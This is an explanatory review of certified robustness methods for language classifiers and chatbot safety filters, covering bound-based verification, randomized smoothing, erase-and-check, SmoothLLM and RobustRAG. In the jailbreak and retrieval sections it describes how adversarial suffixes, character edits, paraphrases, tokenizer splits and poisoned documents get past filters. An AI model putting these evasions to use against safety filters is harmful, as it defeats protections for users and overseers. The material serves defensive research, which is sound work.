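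In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the linear bounds on products. Their method, BuFFeT, starts from the observation that each product has a second upper bound, which in the example is

qk ≤ 1.5q + 2.5k − 3.75.

This bound alone is no better, because it also allows a product of 4.75. But any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound. With equal weights, the terms in e cancel and the limit falls to 4.25.

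The smaller of two bounds A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so choosing the weights amounts to bounding a ReLU neuron, a well-studied problem. A fast version of BuFFeT selects one of the two bounds for each product by a simple rule. A slower version adjusts all the weights by gradient steps until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 140 tasks each, again altering one word but with an ℓ1 budget. The slower version increased the certified radius by up to 3.6 times for six-layer Transformers, and the fast version by up to 1.8 times. Gains were small or absent with one layer. The table gives average times per task on SST with two graphics processors.

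| Model | Shi and colleagues' bounds | BuFFeT, fast version | BuFFeT, slower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| 3 layers | 1.1 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 102 seconds |
| 6 layers | 11.4 seconds | 12.6 seconds | 974 seconds |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 281 seconds |

The 3.6 figure is the largest gain on any task, and it is measured against a method from 2020, not DeepT. Liu and colleagues also ran a small test against a newer method that tightens the softmax bounds. For a three-layer model at a fixed budget, the softmax method improved the guaranteed margin between the two classes by 1.2%, BuFFeT by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%. More of the remaining looseness in that model's bounds may therefore come from softmax than from products.

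### A ball around an embedding is not a list of words

Jia and colleagues' certificates cover a list of real substitutes for every word. The text certificates from Shi and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues cover a ball, which is all points within a given distance of one word's embedding. A ball certificate covers real substitutions only if the ball is large enough to contain the substitutes' embeddings.

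Suppose a word's embedding is at (0, 0) and its two substitutes are at (0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1). A certified ball of radius 0.3 around the word contains neither substitute. A ball that contains both needs a radius of 0.61, and it extends as far in the opposite direction, where there may be words with other meanings. The smallest box around the three points has about a tenth of that ball's area, so a proof for the box may succeed when a proof for the ball fails.

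Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball may contain few meaningful words. They suggest using BuFFeT as the verifier within a general method by Casadio and colleagues for verifying language classifiers. That method can use boxes drawn around meaningful alternatives.

When only one word changes, a ball certificate also adds little to direct testing. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 300,000 variants with one changed word, and a small classifier can process all of them. Shi and colleagues did much the same to find the nearest harmful word. Bounds become necessary when several words change, but certified radii are then smaller. For a three-layer network on Yelp, the radius fell from 0.072 with one altered word to 0.035 with two, even though the two-word test used shorter sentences.

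Balls make more sense for sound or images, where nearby points are also real inputs. But balls around word embeddings can show which words a classifier relies on. In a test on SST, the words with the smallest certified radii, relative to the length of their embeddings, expressed stronger sentiment than the words chosen using gradients.

A list of substitutes also can't capture every paraphrase. "I was bored by the film" means much the same as "The film was dull", but no word-for-word substitution turns one into the other, so a certificate for the second sentence doesn't cover the first. A box around the embeddings of known paraphrases would cover a new one only if its embedding fell inside the box. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. Lists can also contain poor substitutes. One of Huang and colleagues' variants changes "fails loudly" to "fails aloud", which few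 people would write.

### How large a model can be

The largest language models bounded in these studies are Liu and colleagues' six-layer Transformers and TinyBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, though other groups may have bounded larger ones. The six-layer models have 512 units in each layer and about 9 million weights, not counting the word embeddings, while current language models have billions. In 2020, Shi and colleagues considered BERT itself too difficult to bound tightly.

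Depth is the main obstacle, because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. Deeper models also take longer to verify, and going from three to six layers made verification roughly ten times slower for Liu and colleagues' models. To get tighter bounds, both groups removed a standard Transformer step that repeatedly divides values by a measure of their spread, which is itself uncertain and can be close to zero. This reduced accuracy only slightly in their small models, but the resulting certificates don't apply to standard Transformers.

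Training a larger model with bounds from the start might keep the bounds tight, but Jia and colleagues' results are discouraging. Their certified network was less accurate on its training data than the ordinary network was on new reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimization might help.

Models that write text add a difficulty, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. If an attack might change the first word, the bounds have to cover every continuation, much as a verifier has to follow every later route an agent could take after a single uncertified action. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation.

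Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it uses only the model's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used it to certify BERT against synonym substitution the same year Shi and colleagues bounded three-layer Transformers.

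## Certifying text classifiers against edits by random deletion and substitution

The interval bounds in the previous section assume a fixed number of positions, so they can't cover attacks that insert or delete words. If "the film was dull" becomes "honestly the film was dull", every original word moves over by one position and the text gains a fifth position.

RanMASK, a smoothing method for word substitutions, replaces random words with a placeholder, but this doesn't solve the problem either. A masked copy of a five-word text still has five positions, so it never matches a masked copy of a four-word text. Deleting the words instead leaves no placeholders, so both versions of the sentence can become "film dull".

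*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) used random deletion to certify malware detectors against changes within a limited edit distance. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the certificate to text and to more than two classes.

### When every altered token disappears

The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the text, deletes each token in each copy independently with probability p, and takes a vote over the copies' predicted classes. Let μ be the share of copies assigned to the class with the most votes.

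Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens, and apply the same random deletions to the clean and attacked texts. With probability pʳ, all r altered tokens disappear. The two copies are then identical and get the same answer. In the worst case, every other copy that voted for the top class now votes against it, so the top class keeps a share of at least μ − (1 − pʳ). With two classes, it still wins if this is more than half, which means

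pʳ > 1.5 − μ.

For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.55. The certificate covers five substitutions, because 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) is above 0.55 and 0.9⁶ (about 0.53) is below it. With more than two classes, the right-hand side changes from 1.5 − μ to 1 − (μ − μ′)/2, where μ′ is the runner-up's share.

Similar reasoning covers insertions. If the attacker inserts k tokens, all of them are deleted with probability pᵏ, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as copies of the clean text. The top class therefore gets at least pᵏμ of the votes. In the example, this bound stays above half for up to six insertions.

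Random deletion removes each token with probability p, so it removes the same k tokens as an attacker with probability pᵏ. Randomly shortened copies of the attacked text are therefore distributed like the copies of the clean text that lack those k tokens. The classifier mislabels a share 1 − μ of all clean copies. Even if every mislabeled copy lacks the k tokens, the mislabeled share of the copies that lack them is only (1 − μ)/pᵏ, which stays below half for up to 21 deletions.

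A substitution is the attacker's strongest edit because it removes one token and adds another but counts as a single edit. The formula for r substitutions therefore covers any mixture of r edits. Both papers also list radii for attackers limited to certain edits, but they label each radius by the edits that would undo the attack, so the radius listed for insertions applies to an attacker who can only delete tokens.

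The general proof uses the longest sequence of tokens that the original and edited texts both contain in the same order. Huang and colleagues couldn't apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the exact worst case for Gaussian noise, so the true radius may be larger than the certified one.

### What a high deletion rate costs

Even if the classifier gives every copy the same answer, the deletion rate p and the radius r must satisfy pʳ > 1/2. This limits the radius to 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves the classifier less text.

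Classifiers can still recognize large program files after most of the bytes are deleted. On one malware dataset, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one less than the maximum at that deletion rate. Radii of this size matter in practice because 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Results were worse on a second dataset, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

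The CERT-ED tests used five English datasets and RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The researchers trained RoBERTa further on texts with words deleted. AG-News contains news articles labelled by topic, IMDB contains film reviews, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews are used to test the detection of unreliable news. In these tests, an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word.

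| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy / median radius, 90% deleted | Accuracy / median radius, 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% / 3 | 25.1% / 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% / 2 | 68.0% / 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% / 6 | 84.2% / 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% / 6 | 86.9% / 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% / 5 | 85.8% / 16 |

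At a 99% deletion rate, an AG-News text of average length usually loses every word, and accuracy is no better than guessing among the four topics. SpamAssassin and LUN reach the maximum median radius at 90%, so on these datasets the deletion rate limits the certificate more than the classifier does.

The medians also give a lower limit on certified accuracy. At 90% deletion, at least half of the LUN articles had a radius of at least 6, and the classifier misclassified 1.7% of articles. Certified accuracy at six edits was therefore at least 48%. The same calculation gives at least 38% for IMDB at two edits.

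Certifying a text takes 1,000 runs of the model to choose the answer and 4,000 more to compute the radius, which holds with 95% confidence. Because the copies are short, CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK. The two methods had similar median radii, but a radius in edit distance covers many more texts than a radius of the same size that counts only substitutions.

Huang and colleagues also ran attacks that could make more changes than the certificates cover. On IMDB, a word-substitution attack reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 8.0%, and CERT-ED's from 87.9% to 54.0%. Surprisingly, RanMASK did better than CERT-ED on AG-News against an attack that also inserts words, with 77.3% accuracy compared with 67.9%. This comparison partly reflects speed, because the attacks had a time limit and the faster CERT-ED classifier answered about twice as many of the attacker's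 queries (8,891 on average, compared with 4,253).

### Deleting more from longer texts

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about 23 words of a 230-word text but only five of a 50-word text. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) try to keep the same number of words whatever the text's length. For a text of n tokens, they set the deletion rate to 1 − k/n, where k is the target number of tokens to keep, but never below a fixed minimum. If k is 23 and the minimum is 90%, a 460-word text has a rate of 95%, which raises its maximum radius from 6 to 13. Texts under 230 words stay at 90%, because a lower rate could leave them with no certificate.

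The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the deletion rate. Even copies from which every altered token has been deleted no longer have the same probabilities as before. The proof therefore assumes the least favourable classifier, which is right mostly on copies whose length the attack makes less likely. The bound depends only on the vote shares, the lengths of the two texts and the number of tokens they share in order, so an algorithm can check every combination of the numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions. For six edits, there are 28 combinations.

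AdaptDel used the same 5,000 model runs per text on four datasets: IMDB, SpamAssassin, LUN and Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. Together, the two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, with the largest gains on the longest texts. They lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

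Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly one million to ten million.

### A certificate from a single run

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify text classifiers without sampling. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance, and here an edit changes one character. Their method, LipsLev, limits how much one edit can change the margin, the gap between the scores of the top class and a rival. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If it is 1 and the smallest margin is 2.6, two edits can't change the answer. The certificate is deterministic and takes one run of the network.

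Computing the constant requires a distance between sequences of vectors, because a network's inner layers don't output characters. This distance adds up the length of each inserted or deleted vector and how far each substituted vector moved. Each layer can multiply the distance by at most a factor that depends on the layer's weights, and the product of these factors limits how much an edit can change the margin. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps the constant at or below 1.

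This constraint lowers accuracy considerably. On sentences from film reviews, one kind of network reached 87.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 66.6% with the constraint. With ordinary training, however, the computed constant was 129 and no sentence had a certificate.

On AG-News, the most accurate constrained network classified 74.8% of texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.8% of texts for one edit and 13.9% for two. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested every variant with one edit, the network classified all of them correctly for 62.1% of texts. Loose bounds therefore account for much of the gap between 74.8% and 38.8%. That test took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also adapted interval bounds to insertions and deletions, but this required running the network's first layer on every variant, up to 85,686 for one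 text, and was slower than testing the variants directly.

These networks had only one convolutional layer. Extending the method to Transformers is difficult because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and because changing one character can alter how a tokenizer divides the text. For now, getting an edit-distance certificate for a large classifier takes thousands of runs.

### Replacing words with random synonyms

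Edit-distance certificates also cover edits that should change the label. Removing "not" from "the plot is not dull" is a single edit, so a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 on that sentence must give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong. This may be one reason certified radii for film reviews are small. Limiting the attacker to synonyms avoids most such cases.

SAFER (2020) certifies classifiers against synonym substitutions by randomly replacing words with members of their synonym sets. Its proof resembles the one for deletion. Suppose a word and the attacker's substitute have synonym sets of equal size that share 90% of their members. The random draws for the two texts can then be paired so that they produce the same word 90% of the time. With two such substitutions, the paired copies match 81% of the time, so a vote share of 95% can fall to 76% at worst.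 The overlap between synonym sets plays the same role as the deletion rate p, so the synonym list determines both the size of the guarantee and the attacks it covers.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) applies smoothing with synonyms to large language models. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance, and the method keeps only the most important ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing random words in each with synonyms from a dictionary and other lists. Next, it groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The language model classifies each remaining copy, and the method returns the majority answer.

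With GPT-3.5, CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 changed words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. RanMASK's radii on the same shortened texts were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Without the clustering step, CluCERT's radii were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method.

The certificate depends on the chance Δ that at least one of the attacker's d changed words is among the s words that a copy keeps. For a shortened text of n words,

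Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If copies keep 5 of 20 words and the attacker changes 2, Δ is 0.45. With two classes, the certificate requires μ − γΔ > 0.5, where γ is the largest chance that the answer changes when a copy keeps a changed word.

Setting γ to 1 would be safe, but Wang and colleagues set it to roughly μ. In the example with μ = 0.92, γ = 1 gives 0.47 and no certificate, while γ = 0.92 gives 0.51 and a certificate for two changes. They justify this by assuming that whether a copy keeps a changed word is roughly independent of the model's answer on the clean text. But an attacker would choose the words that matter most, and copies that keep those words are probably right more often than average. The attack could then change more votes than the formula allows for.

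The synonym step also weakens the proof, which assumes that if a copy keeps none of the changed words, the clean and attacked versions are identical after synonyms are filled in. They can still differ, because the synonyms depend on the word being replaced, and the attacker has changed that word. For example, "good" and "decent" may have different synonyms. SAFER accounts for this through the overlap between synonym sets, but CluCERT's formula has no term for that overlap.

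The clustering step has a similar problem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 copies get the top class, and clustering keeps 700, 665 of which get that class. That raises the class's vote share from 80% to 95%, which increases the radius. But Δ limits how much an attack can change the vote over all copies, not over the ones clustering keeps, and an attack could change which group is largest. Wang and colleagues prove that the computed radius grows when clustering raises this share, but not that the larger radius is valid.

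The radius also counts changes to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could alter the importance ranking and replace several words of the shortened text, so even a valid radius for the shortened text wouldn't apply to the original. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as worst-case guarantees. A valid certificate for the shortened text would need γ = 1, replacement words chosen only from the words a copy keeps, and no clustering.

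## Certifying a filter for harmful prompts

Many chatbots have a filter in front of the language model, a text classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe. An attacker tries to make the filter label a harmful prompt safe, often by adding text to the prompt. The smoothed classifiers in the previous section had to protect every label, but a filter needs to protect only the harmful label, because users have no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), two of whom had also developed policy smoothing, use this fact to get a much simpler certificate with a method they call erase-and-check.

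### Checking every shortened version

Suppose a school's homework assistant must refuse requests for quiz answers, and its filter flags "Send me the quiz answers". An attacker appends "purple lamp seven", and the filter no longer flags the prompt. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last word, its last two words, and so on up to a limit of d words. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. Here, erasing three words leaves the original request, which the filter flags.

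If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request P, one of the versions that the filter checks is P itself. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt. This proof works for any filter and requires no search for attacks. If the filter's answers vary at random, erase-and-check is at least as likely to flag the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag P.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this rate using AdvBench, a public collection of 520 such requests. The language model Llama 2 detected 92% of them when used as a filter. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, detected all 120 requests that the researchers had kept out of its training. Without erase-and-check, an attack that added only 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

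The same argument covers text inserted elsewhere in the prompt. For a single inserted block, the procedure erases each block of up to d consecutive tokens. For scattered tokens, it erases each set of up to d tokens. The certified rates stay at 92% and 100% in both cases.

A majority vote over the same shortened versions would give a weaker guarantee. Versions that still contain part of the attack or have lost part of the request may look safe. Kumar and colleagues show that when d is 20, such a vote can't certify against suffixes of more than 10 tokens.

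### The cost in time and false alarms

Raising d doesn't lower the certified rate, but it requires more checks, and each check is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. The table shows the number of checks for a prompt of 100 tokens. The figures in the last column hold if the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 versions of a safe prompt and these errors are independent.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check | Chance of a false alarm |
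|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Up to 3 tokens anywhere | 166,751 | Over 99.9% |

Covering 20 scattered tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁰ checks. In practice, a filter's errors on similar versions tend to occur together, so false alarms would be less frequent than in the table. But if errors were independent, keeping the false alarm rate in the second row at 2% would require a filter that wrongly flags only one version in 90,000.

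Erase-and-check raised few false alarms in tests by Kumar and colleagues. They used ChatGPT to write safe prompts, such as questions about solar energy and Marie Curie. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter labelled 97% of these prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. For single blocks of up to 30 tokens, the DistilBERT version raised two false alarms in 120 prompts. DistilBERT's training had included shortened versions of safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the blocks grew longer.

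The test prompts were short, which kept the number of checks low. Safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, and a 14-token prompt contains only 105 blocks of any length. Even so, checking for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of usefulness. In a test of how well chatbots followed 541 harmless instructions, erase-and-check lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63.2% to 47.2% and roughly halved that of Vicuna, a smaller open model.

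Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. "Send me the quiz answers once the deadline has passed" is a reasonable request, but without its last five words it becomes "Send me the quiz answers", which the filter should flag. Any procedure guaranteed to catch a harmful prompt no matter which five words an attacker appends must also flag the full request, because an attacker could append "once the deadline has passed".

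Checking fewer versions saves time but weakens the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the shortened versions, they still detected over 90% of prompts with attack suffixes of up to 20 tokens. But the random selection includes the original request only about 30% of the time, so the proof would guarantee a detection rate of only about 30%. The other detections depend on the filter flagging versions that are missing part of the request or still contain part of the suffix.

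### How accurate the filter is on new requests

The proof turns a filter's measured accuracy into a guarantee, so the guarantee depends on how good the measurement is. Detecting 120 out of 120 harmful requests shows, with 95% confidence, a true detection rate of at least 97.5% on similar requests. AdvBench consists mostly of short, direct commands, while many of the safe prompts are encyclopedia-style questions, so the filter may have learned to recognize this difference in style.

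*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public filter models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the highest overall accuracy classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly, but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suggests that the benchmark prompts may have been in its training data. A similar drop in a filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests would lower the certified rate of erase-and-check. The 33.8% figure is not an estimate of that rate, because the test included attacks.

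Researchers have also tried to prove, rather than test, that a filter recognizes harmful text. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each filter, recorded the vectors entering its final layer, and drew boxes around them. The final layer is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in each box. For all three filters, the boxes contained points that the filter would label safe.

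This does not show that the filters miss real prompts, because such points may not correspond to any text, as with points in the boxes around word embeddings. Even a successful proof might have covered few new prompts. In a separate test with the Llama filter, one box around 9,900 harmful texts contained only 23 of 100 other harmful texts.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption that attacks are fragile

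*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) checks the model's responses instead of filtering the prompt. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and runs the language model on every copy. A judge program decides whether each response is objectionable, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority. The method relies on the finding that the meaningless strings some attacks add to a prompt are fragile. Changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

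The SmoothLLM certificate assumes that an attack works if fewer than k of its characters are changed and always fails otherwise. The rest of the proof is counting. Suppose an attacker added 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt. On average, 10 of the changed characters are in the added text, and the chance that at least 8 are is 86%. If k is 8, each copy therefore has an 86% chance of stopping the attack, and the chance that at least half of ten copies stop it is 99.9%.

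The counting is correct, but the assumption is unproven, and Robey and colleagues describe it as a simplification. Their guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a string that still works after character changes. Erase-and-check's proof covers every suffix within the limit, including undiscovered ones.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it didn't hold. As more characters changed, the success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially towards a level above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted success rate after k changes was

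0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. Attacks written in ordinary language were harder to disrupt, because their effect depends on meaning rather than exact spelling.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead assume that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. On the fitted curve, the success rate falls below 5% at k = 6. In the example above, there is a 0.98 probability that at least 6 of the changed characters are in the added text. Each copy therefore stops the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and the probability that at least half of ten copies stop it is above 99.9%.

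This assumption is more realistic, but it still depends on measurement. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curve must be refitted for each combination of model and attack, so it can't predict how a new attack will behave.

The curve also averages over many prompts, while the theorem needs ε to hold for each attacked prompt. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every prompt succeeds on 5% of its copies, in which case the vote almost always stops it. It could also mean that 5% of prompts succeed on every copy. The vote would then stop none of these, and the overall rate of successful defence would be 95% rather than 99.9%.

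### Voting on random subsets of tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of smoothing that avoids assumptions about the attack. Each copy of the prompt keeps the operator's instructions but only a random subset of the user's tokens, much as in random deletion for text classifiers. The researchers trained Llama 3 to recognize harmful requests from these fragments, and the system decides whether to refuse or comply by a vote across the copies.

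If the attacker replaces r of the user's n tokens and each copy shows k tokens, a copy shows none of the replaced ones with probability

ρ = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

This count is the same as in CluCERT's formula and holds for every attack. As in the proof for random deletion, the attacker may control the answer on all the other copies, so the winning answer needs a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ. The system estimates the vote shares from 100,000 samples with 99.9% confidence.

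However, the published theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, while its proof gives 2 − 2ρ. The difference matters at the recommended setting, where each copy shows 70% of the tokens. If the attacker replaces one token, ρ is 0.3 and the published condition requires a lead of 0.4, which a unanimous vote meets. But 70% of the copies show the replaced token, and if it changes the answer in all of them, the attacker wins by 70% to 30%. The correct condition requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

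The correct condition therefore certifies no changed tokens at this setting, so the average certified radius of about 15 tokens that Cheng and colleagues report is not a valid guarantee. Showing only 10% of the tokens could certify up to six changed tokens, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 67.9% at the recommended setting to 34.2%.

The proof also compares prompts of equal length, so it doesn't cover tokens that an attacker adds. The defence may still be useful in practice. In tests, it reduced one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, a result that doesn't depend on the theorem.

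### Repairing the disrupted copies

Random changes also make harmless prompts harder to understand. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which Lin and colleagues proposed in May 2026, therefore adds a repair step. It changes random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then makes the copy readable again, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. The language model responds to the repaired copies, and the system refuses the request if at least half of the responses are refusals.

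The theorem concerns α, the probability that a single copy leads to a refusal. With N copies, the system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/2N).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, an exact calculation shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough. The bound that Lin and colleagues call tight requires at least 0.89.

The more serious limitation is that α depends on the attack, and researchers can measure it only for attacks they have. To calculate how much of the prompt to disrupt, Lin and colleagues also assume that α rises at or above a fixed rate as disruption increases. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant, as in LipsLev, only limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises.

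The table gives their results for Vicuna. The first three columns of figures show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows accuracy on harmless instructions.

| Defence | Attack with meaningless strings | First attack in ordinary language | Second attack in ordinary language | Accuracy on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
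| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The repair step preserved nearly all of the model's usefulness, while erase-and-check was better at stopping the first attack in ordinary language. When the researchers adapted that attack to each defence, it succeeded 12% of the time against erase-and-check and 22% against disrupt-and-rectify.

### Reworded requests and the model's answers

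The proof for erase-and-check requires the attacked prompt to contain the original request intact. If an attacker changes "Send me the quiz answers" to "Send me the quizz answers", erasing words can't recover the original. The same is true of a paraphrase such as "What should I write in each box of the test?" The filter may still flag both prompts, but the certificate for the original request doesn't cover them.

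Extending the method to replaced tokens would take far more computation. Erasing a token undoes an insertion, but undoing a replacement requires guessing the original token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt would need about three million checks to cover a single replacement. Voting on random subsets avoids the guessing, but its guarantee covers only a small number of changed tokens. A paraphrase may change most of the words, which is more than any of these guarantees cover.

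Another difficulty is that users send text, which the tokenizer then splits into tokens. If an attacker adds "heet" directly after "answers", the tokenizer might split the result into "answer" and "sheet". Erasing the last token then leaves "answer", not the original word. The proof covers an attacker who adds whole tokens, but not one whose text changes how the original prompt is split. Erasing characters instead of tokens would cover this case too, but would require more checks.

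Even a valid certificate applies only to the filter's label. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the harmful requests, and the language model might refuse or answer those. The model can also give a harmful answer to a prompt that the filter correctly labelled safe. SmoothLLM and disrupt-and-rectify smoothing examine the model's responses, but they use a judge to classify them, and their theorems don't account for the judge's mistakes.

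## Certifying generated answers when some documents or training data are corrupted

A prompt filter chooses between two labels, but a language model's answer can be any text. Many chatbots and search engines base their answers on documents they look up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so an attacker who publishes a web page can influence an answer without touching the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this on a small Llama 3.1 system that checks factual claims. One altered passage misled the system in 35.7% of cases, two in 54.0% and three in 72.0%.

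### Why free text is hard to certify

"Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" all correctly name the highest mountain, but a simple vote would count them as three answers. A certificate that required identical wording would fail because of such harmless differences. Changing one token can also alter everything the model writes after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers.

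Bounding the network's outputs doesn't help either. The attacker can write anything in a document, so the corrupted input can be far from the original.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, solve this by certifying how a system combines several outputs. Their certificate covers the quality of the answer, not its wording. It gives a minimum score, measured by comparing the answer with a reference answer, that holds under every permitted attack. For short questions, the score is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

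### One answer per document

The RobustRAG system runs the language model on each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls every answer based on a corrupted document. The proof relies only on the other answers staying the same, so it works for a model of any size. This is the covering argument used for images cut into pieces, applied to documents instead.

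Suppose a multiple-choice question gets seven votes for answer A and two for answer B from nine documents. An attacker who rewrites two documents can switch at most two votes from A to B, which leaves A ahead 5 to 4. Rewriting three could switch a third vote and change the answer to B.

An attacker who adds documents has less choice over which ones drop out, because the new documents push out those that the search engine ranked lowest. If the two lowest-ranked documents were the ones that favoured B, all seven votes for A remain, and adding two documents can at best leave the result at 7 to 2. Xiang and colleagues mainly study this kind of attack.

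For free text, RobustRAG counts keywords instead of whole answers. It ignores answers of "I don't know", extracts the keywords from the rest, and counts each keyword at most once per answer. A keyword is kept if it appears in at least 20% of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. The same language model then answers the question using the kept keywords, without the documents.

Suppose nine honest documents and one malicious one each produce an answer, so a keyword needs two mentions to be kept. "Everest" appears in eight honest answers, so it is always kept. "Nepal" and "Himalayas" appear in one each, so the attacker can decide whether each is kept by mentioning it or not. "Fuji" appears in no honest answer, so it can get at most one mention and is never kept. That leaves four possible sets of keywords. The certification procedure runs the model on all four and takes the lowest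 score. If the attacker can decide whether to keep or drop more than 15 keywords, there are too many sets to check and the procedure gives no certificate.

This calculation requires the clean documents and the correct answer. It therefore measures how robust the system is on test questions, but a user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

### What RobustRAG guarantees for short answers

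Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA. The system retrieved ten web pages per question, and the attacker could inject one. With the language model Mistral-7B, keyword counting gave 71% clean accuracy and 38% certified accuracy. An ordinary system that reads all ten pages together had 69% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, because a single page could control its answer. With only 100 questions, each percentage could be off by up to about 10 points.

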